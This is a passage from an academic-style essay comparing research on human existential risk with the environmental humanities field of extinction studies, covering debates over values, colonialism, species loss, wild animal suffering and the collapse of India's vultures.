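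Valuing intelligence does not logically entail ranking people by it. A person can think the loss of all music would be terrible without thinking that violinists have a stronger right to life than tone-deaf people. Bostrom's definition likewise specifies what kind of life must continue, without giving clever people a greater claim to life than others.

But Colebrook's suspicion has some basis. Bostrom's 2002 list of existential risks includes "dysgenic" pressures, meaning that less intellectually accomplished people might have more children until civilisation can no longer sustain itself. He thought this would happen so slowly that other developments would overtake it. Even so, in this entry some people's children count as a threat to humanity's potential, which is very close to what Colebrook describes, and twentieth-century eugenics movements sterilised people on similar grounds.

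Schuster and Woods only partly agree with Colebrook. They would rather broaden the idea of intelligence to include emotional, ethical and ecological kinds than give it up, and they point out that Colebrook cannot avoid judging and calculating either. They also want to keep institutions that protect people's rights, and such institutions have to last and to weigh competing claims. Colebrook distrusts any campaign for indefinite survival, but it is hard to see how someone who held that view consistently could object to the extinction of the albatross.

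### Whose world would end?

Mitchell asks who is speaking when someone warns of the end of the world. In *Extinction* (2020), Noah Theriault and Mitchell criticise popular writing about mass extinction, such as David Wallace-Wells's magazine essay "The Uninhabitable Earth", for placing the catastrophe in the future and treating all of humanity as its victim. They cite the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Powys Whyte, who argues that colonisation has already forced Indigenous peoples to live in what their ancestors would have considered a dystopia, without many of the plants and animals that had shaped their lives. Theriault and Mitchell do not mention existential-risk studies, and their complaint applies at least as well to environmental humanities scholars who invoke a sixth mass extinction without saying who caused it.

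Mitchell's book *Revenant Ecologies* (2023) extends the argument to conservation. According to Fibisan's *Review of Revenant Ecologies* (2024), Mitchell objects that talk of mass death makes extinction sound like something that just happens, when people and institutions cause it. One of the book's cases is the destruction of the Inuit's sled dogs, which also broke the kinship between the dogs and the people and damaged a whole way of living. Duffy's *Book review* (2024) highlights Mitchell's attack on Half-Earth, the biologist E. O. Wilson's plan to reserve half the planet for nature. Mitchell argues that apocalyptic visions of the environment can entrench structures of power and oppression. Duffy adds that several critics of Half-Earth have warned that it could lead to the removal of marginalised people from land that scientists consider rich in species.

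Mitchell and Aadita Chaudhury directly criticized writers on human extinction in a 2020 article in the journal *International Relations*. They argued that "the world" in such writing usually means a white, Western one, and that these writers plan to rebuild existing power structures after a disaster. One of their examples was the economist Robin Hanson, who proposed in 2008 that refuges might protect humanity from extinction. Hanson reasoned that a hundred survivors could not run an industrial society, or perhaps even a farming one, and might have to start again as hunter-gatherers. He suggested that it might therefore make sense to stock a refuge with "real hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers", perhaps in rotation to keep their skills fresh. They would need enough discipline to stay inside until it was safe to leave.

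Mitchell and Chaudhury wrote that Hanson "quite literally" suggested imprisoning and enslaving people of colour to bring about a "re-generation of whiteness". Hanson replied on his blog that he had meant to hire willing people and pay them. He asked why anyone would assume that a hiker who proposes taking an experienced hunter-gatherer as a guide means to enslave that person. He added that he did not much care what race the survivors were, and that repopulating the world with people of colour would be an odd way to promote whiteness.

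Hanson is right about the main charge. The passage does not propose force, and "disciplined enough to wait" most naturally describes people with self-control. But it does not mention consent or payment either, and it presents living peoples mainly as a means of restarting progress towards industry. Mitchell and Chaudhury also criticised this idea of history as a ladder with modern Western society at the top, and Hanson's reply about hiring does not address that criticism.

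Their wider argument applies to some plans for recovery but not to preventing extinction. A war or virus that killed everyone would kill the Potawatomi and the Inuit too, and peoples who have survived one catastrophe have as much reason as anyone to avoid another. Apocalyptic warnings also do not always serve the powerful. *Apocalypse from Below* places Mitchell and Chaudhury among those who think such warnings encourage authoritarian and discriminatory policies, but notes that other political theorists have begun to defend the warnings.

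A more practical objection concerns consent. Schuster told The Good Robot about a lecture in which a well-known scholar of existential risk suggested studying how to make volcanoes erupt on command to cool the planet. Schuster said that many of those volcanoes are on islands where Indigenous people live, and that the lecturer did not mention asking them.

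## Where do the two fields meet, and where do their values still conflict?

Some people who work on existential risk share the doubts that Schuster, Woods and Mitchell have raised about it. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, Beard and Torres (2024) describe the field's history up to 2020 as three waves, which differ in their values and methods. The waves overlap, and many researchers have moved between them without changing their views much.

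### Three waves

The first wave, which began with Bostrom's 2002 paper, combined transhumanism with a form of utilitarianism in which the world gets better as it gains happy lives. Bostrom estimated that if humanity's descendants turned whole planets into computers, 10³⁸ simulated people could live in our supercluster of galaxies every century. Researchers usually studied one danger at a time, such as an asteroid or an engineered virus, tracing how it might kill everyone and looking for a point where that sequence of events could be stopped.

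The second wave grew out of effective altruism after 2009. Members of this movement use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. They did not have to be transhumanists, and many started with global poverty, then turned to the far future because most of the people who will ever live may live then. Others campaigned against factory farming, so the movement took animals seriously, though seldom in its work on existential risk.

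Researchers in the third wave borrow from disaster studies and environmental science, which brings them closer to the environmental humanities. The Copenhagen scholars Hin-Yan Liu, Kristian Lauta and Matthijs Maas distinguish a hazard, such as a huge volcanic eruption, from the weaknesses that make it deadly, such as a food system that fails when sunlight dims. A fragile society might collapse after a shock that a sturdier one would survive.

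Karin Kuhlemann, a lawyer and philosopher, complains that research on human-extinction risk prefers "sexy" risks, which are sudden and technological, to "unsexy" ones such as soil erosion and biodiversity loss. Unsexy risks build up slowly, and people get used to each new level of damage. Van Dooren's "dull edge" describes much the same process. Kuhlemann also distinguishes Going Extinct, which harms living people, from Being Extinct, which means that future value never comes about. She thinks extinction is bad because of the first.

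The philosopher Adrian Currie describes an existential risk as, at base, "a threat to some thing's existence". A vulture species or a language could face an existential risk in that sense, though Currie adds that existential-risk researchers typically study threats to humanity or civilisation.

The third wave has not become dominant. Beard and Torres thought that perhaps a significant majority of researchers were still effective altruists with longtermist convictions. The third wave also disagrees with extinction studies on some points. Kuhlemann lists overpopulation among the "unsexy" risks and traces these risks to how people have children and earn a living, whereas Mitchell blames particular institutions and O'Key wants an analysis of capitalism.

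### Who decides what counts as a disaster?

Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Bostrom's institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp at the Cambridge centre when they wrote *Democratising Risk* in 2021. They argue that research on human-extinction risk has mixed up questions about how a catastrophe could happen and how likely it is with questions about whether human extinction would be bad and what sort of society is worth having.

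Defining existential risk in terms of humanity's "potential" is a problem because nobody can say what threatens that potential without first deciding what it is. Ord suggests that humanity should make itself safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to become. Cremer and Kemp reply that people cannot tell when they are safe until they know which futures would be disasters. For example, some people would think a ban on a dangerous technology made the world safer, while a transhumanist would think it ruined the future.

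People who disagree about why extinction would be bad could still work together on its causes if researchers kept the two questions separate. The philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns thinks extinction would be wrong because of the suffering and trauma it could cause, not because billions of people would never be born. Nick Bostrom does count the loss of those future lives, but both could use the same study of a virus that might cause extinction.

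Extinction studies does not separate facts from ethics in this way. Van Dooren's description of how albatrosses raise a chick is also his argument for caring about them. But the distinction would still be useful there, because counting extinct genera, as Wiens and Saban do, cannot establish whether van Dooren is right about what the living owe them.

Cremer and Kemp also want more people to decide which risks are worth taking, through surveys and citizens' assemblies. Fear of extinction could otherwise become an excuse for emergency rule. They cite a study of natural disasters in which more people died where governments used more emergency powers, even after accounting for the disaster's severity. They think ordinary citizens would be very unlikely to sacrifice a billion living people for a tiny improvement in the odds of a technological utopia.

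The consultation Cremer and Kemp propose would answer Schuster's complaint about the lecturer who did not mention asking the islanders before setting off their volcanoes. It would do less for other species, because Cremer and Kemp replace Bostrom's "intelligent life" with *Homo sapiens* and would consult only humans. Most democracies allow factory farming, so a fairer vote among humans would not necessarily be fairer to chickens or vultures.

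### Could the loss of other species destroy humanity?

If the loss of other species could bring down civilisation, both fields would have reason to prevent it, whatever their values. In *Existential risk due to ecosystem collapse*, Kareiva and Carranza (2018) see the main environmental threats to civilisation as climate change, disrupted freshwater and ocean acidification, rather than species loss. The paper draws on Kareiva's talk about avoiding species extinction at the Cambridge centre's 2016 conference.

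Kareiva and Carranza think it plausible that losing 90 per cent of species would be apocalyptic, but nobody predicts that. Losing half is possible, yet they see no clear way for even that to end civilisation, because the number of species in any one place often stays about the same as newcomers replace those that disappear. They call extinctions "ethical and spiritual losses, but perhaps not an existential risk".

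They worry about damage that causes more damage. Warming makes soils and permafrost release carbon, which causes more warming. Older environmental problems usually led people to limit the damage. The London smog of 1952 killed 12,000 people, and Britain soon passed pollution controls. Carbon dioxide does its harm much later, so people feel little urgency.

Two stresses can also combine. A heatwave in India in 2012 raised demand for irrigation and air conditioning, and the electricity grid failed for more than 600 million people. Acidification damages the coral and oyster reefs that protect coasts, while climate change brings stronger storms and higher seas. The loss of living things does matter in the reef example, but coastal protection depends on the reef's size and strength, not on how many species live on it.

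Wagner (2026) goes further in *Ecological Collapse is not an Existential Risk*, written on behalf of the EcoResilience Initiative, which looks for the best ways to protect biodiversity. Wagner considers three ways ecological damage might kill everyone: people might run out of a vital resource, an essential natural process might fail, or one collapse might set off others.

Wagner's best-known estimate is that essential services, such as fixing nitrogen, need roughly 5,000 to 100,000 species, or about 1 per cent of all species at most. To reach it, Wagner adds up the species needed for each service, about 1 to 20, and multiplies the total by the number of habitat types on Earth, between 85 and 500. Wagner admits that the list of services is incomplete and leaves out the species that support the ones providing them.

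A bigger problem is that the calculation shows how few species people could manage with if they could choose them, but extinction does not spare the useful ones. Wagner partly answers this objection by saying that people would watch over any species they depended on. That vigilance can't be relied on, because most of India's vultures had died before anyone worked out why. Their decline also counts against Kareiva and Carranza's point about newcomers, since the dogs that replaced the vultures disposed of carcasses badly and spread rabies.

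Wagner argues that collapses do not spread, citing land that recovered after volcanic eruptions and after American forces sprayed Agent Orange, a defoliant, in Vietnam. But plants and animals could return to those places from healthy land nearby, which might not be possible after a worldwide collapse. The Netherlands has lost most of its native biodiversity and is still rich, but this is also weak evidence because the country can import food and animal feed, which the planet as a whole cannot do.

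Wagner disagrees with Kareiva and Carranza less than their titles suggest, because they use different tests. Kareiva and Carranza's test is the end of civilisation "either regionally or globally", and one of their examples is the drought blamed for the collapse of Pueblo societies in the American Southwest. Wagner's species count is an estimate for bare survival, and is meant to be more than enough for "a handful of humans". On Bostrom's definition, it would still be an existential disaster if a handful of people survived but never rebuilt civilisation, so the count cannot by itself support Wagner's title.

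Cremer and Kemp think it is naive to ask whether something "is an existential risk". They would ask how much it adds to the overall danger, given everything else that is going wrong. Wagner answers that ecological damage adds a little, and that some other catastrophe would have to account for most of the danger. That seems right for the loss of species alone, but it is less convincing for ecological damage as a whole, because climate change could be that other catastrophe and Wagner mostly relies on other people's conclusions about it.

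Wagner still cares about nature, and in the same post calls the Earth's biodiversity one of the most beautiful things in the universe. A conservationist can accept every number in the post and still agree with van Dooren that the loss of a species is a disaster, as long as neither claims that the loss will cause human extinction.

### One journal, two conversations

*Cambridge Prisms: Extinction*, a journal founded to publish research on every kind of extinction, has published work from both fields. Its 2024 issue on extinction studies has essays on right whales, the illegal trade in Asian songbirds and the death of languages. In their editorial, Huggan and colleagues call the possible extinction of humans and countless other species perhaps the greatest challenge of our time, but they cite no research on existential risk.

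In 2025 the journal published a review of what could wipe out humanity, from asteroids to artificial intelligence. Its author found that natural dangers are very unlikely to do so, and that human-made dangers are much harder to estimate. The author also repeated Kareiva and Carranza's scepticism about species loss, finding no direct route from it to human extinction.

In a short section on ethics near the end of the review, the author sets out the longtermist case for preventing extinction, then the objections that it neglects people who are suffering now, especially Indigenous peoples, and that very high stakes could excuse authoritarian measures. The author mentions the arguments over colonialism and capitalism but leaves the details to others. The review cites Cremer and Kemp, and Mitchell and Chaudhury, but not Rose, van Dooren or Chrulew.

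Mitchell is therefore the closest thing to a link between the two pieces, since Huggan and colleagues cite her book on conservation. The review also partly answers Schuster's claim that researchers on human extinction ignore animal extinctions. It considers how often disease has helped to wipe out other species (in under 4 per cent of known cases since 1500), but treats humans as too unlike other animals for those extinctions to be much of a guide.

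### Would other species be better off without us?

Ord gives humans a role in the future of other life. According to *In Optimism Lies Urgency*, Hazel's (2020) review of *The Precipice*, he hopes that humanity will heal the damage it has done to the planet, save the biosphere from a brightening Sun, and one day carry life to barren worlds. He also thinks that humans may be the only beings in the universe who can imagine justice and work towards it, in which case their extinction would leave nobody to protect anything else.

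Ord has a point that humans can protect other species, since no other species could deflect an asteroid. But the Sun will not threaten complex life for hundreds of millions of years, and by Ord's own account species generally last between one and ten million, so the albatross will be extinct long before then. People are the main danger to most endangered animals today, which weakens their claim to be guardians. Hazel expects readers to resist Ord's use of "we" for all humanity, because some will ask which people did the damage.

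In a 2018 essay for the *New York Times*, "Would Human Extinction Be a Tragedy?", the American philosopher Todd May weighed the harm humans do, such as factory farming and the destruction of habitats, against the good they bring, such as art, science and their ability to appreciate the world. He concluded that our extinction might make the world better but would still be a tragedy. He added that this gives nobody a reason to kill people who are already alive, since they would suffer and lose a great deal.

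May's comparison depends on factory farming, which people could stop. If they did, much of the case for human extinction would disappear, so the comparison is a better argument for treating animals differently than for humans dying out.

Patricia MacCormack, a philosopher at Anglia Ruskin University, is more radical. In *The Ahuman Manifesto* (2020) she welcomes the gradual disappearance of humans for the sake of other life. Like May, she does not propose to kill anyone, but she wants people to stop having children, give up using animals and care for the creatures that remain.

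The founders of extinction studies do not share her conclusion. They criticise human exceptionalism, but many of the relationships they want to save include people, such as those between the Parsis and vultures. Rose learned much of her ethics from people who regarded dingoes as kin. If those people chose to have no children, their kinship with dingoes would end when they died.

All of these writers assume that it is generally good for wild animals to exist. William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher who helped found effective altruism, doubts it. In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), he says it is plausible, though uncertain, that wild animals' lives are on average worse than nothing. Most fish and insects produce huge numbers of young, most of which soon die. Human activity has probably reduced the number of wild animals, so if he is right, the growth of humanity may have been good for wild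 animals overall.

MacAskill's argument is a serious challenge to extinction studies. Rose and van Dooren see death as something that normally nourishes the next generation. MacAskill considers the same deaths from the point of view of the fish that gets eaten, which gains nothing from nourishing others. The field cannot simply dismiss suffering as irrelevant, because van Dooren himself dwells on how painfully the vultures died.

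Extinction studies has two better answers to MacAskill's doubt. The first is that nobody knows how to measure a wild animal's happiness, let alone the total for all wild animals. The second is that when one species goes extinct, another usually takes its food and may have just as many short-lived young, so even someone who accepts the doubt has little reason to welcome a particular extinction. Van Dooren can also say that a species has a value apart from the happiness of its members, but he would then have to explain how much suffering that value outweighs.

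MacAskill's doubt is also a problem for Ord and MacCormack. If wild animals' lives are mostly bad, Ord's guardians would prolong suffering by saving the biosphere, and the human extinction MacCormack favours would remove the only species that might one day relieve it. *Should Longtermists Mostly Think About Animals?* similarly argues that, for utilitarians who accept longtermism and care about animals, most of the value of preventing human extinction lies either in the animals who will live in the future or in what humans could do to reduce their suffering.

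Few longtermists have gone that far. Browning and Veit (2025) describe longtermism's focus as "almost exclusively human" and point out that MacAskill's book gives the future of animals only one subsection.

### The vultures and a pandemic that kills only humans

Two cases show where the fields' values conflict: the collapse of India's vultures, and an imaginary virus that kills every human but infects no other animal. Neither field has published this comparison, so the judgements that follow are inferences from what members of each field have written about other cases.

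Bostrom would class the vultures' collapse as a local and endurable disaster, even though half a million people may have died as a result. A third-wave researcher would find it more interesting, because it shows how a cheap drug can disable a service that nobody knew they relied on. An effective altruist would also count the poisoned birds' pain as part of the harm.

None of them has an obvious way to count the end of the vultures' way of life. Suppose the birds died out and as many dogs, just as happy, ate the carrion instead. A sum of animal happiness would show no loss. Van Dooren could say exactly what had been lost, but not whether India should spend its next million dollars on vultures or on rabies vaccine, because he has no common measure for the two.

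In the pandemic case, research on human-extinction risk is the stronger field. Kuhlemann would consider the deaths of eight billion people the worst part, while Parfit and Bostrom would say it was the loss of humanity's future. On either view, researchers would have a strong reason to prevent the pandemic and some idea of what to fund.

Researchers who study human-extinction risk would have less to say about what happened to other species after humans died out. Dogs would starve in locked houses, and any species that survived only in captivity would die with its keepers, while many wild animals would recover their old ranges. Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers none of this, and a single figure for lost human lives would also leave out the loss of thousands of separate peoples.

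Extinction studies could describe those losses well. Van Dooren even counts lost futures, asking readers to imagine what a vanished species might have become. Unlike Bostrom, he does not value that future by the number of lives it would contain.

But the methods of extinction studies need time. Van Dooren could visit the captive crows and the Parsis because their losses took decades. A virus that killed everyone within a few months would involve almost none of the slow loss he calls the "dull edge" of extinction, and it would leave nobody to tell the story. To be of any use, scholars in the field would have to write about the loss before it began, when there was nothing yet to witness.
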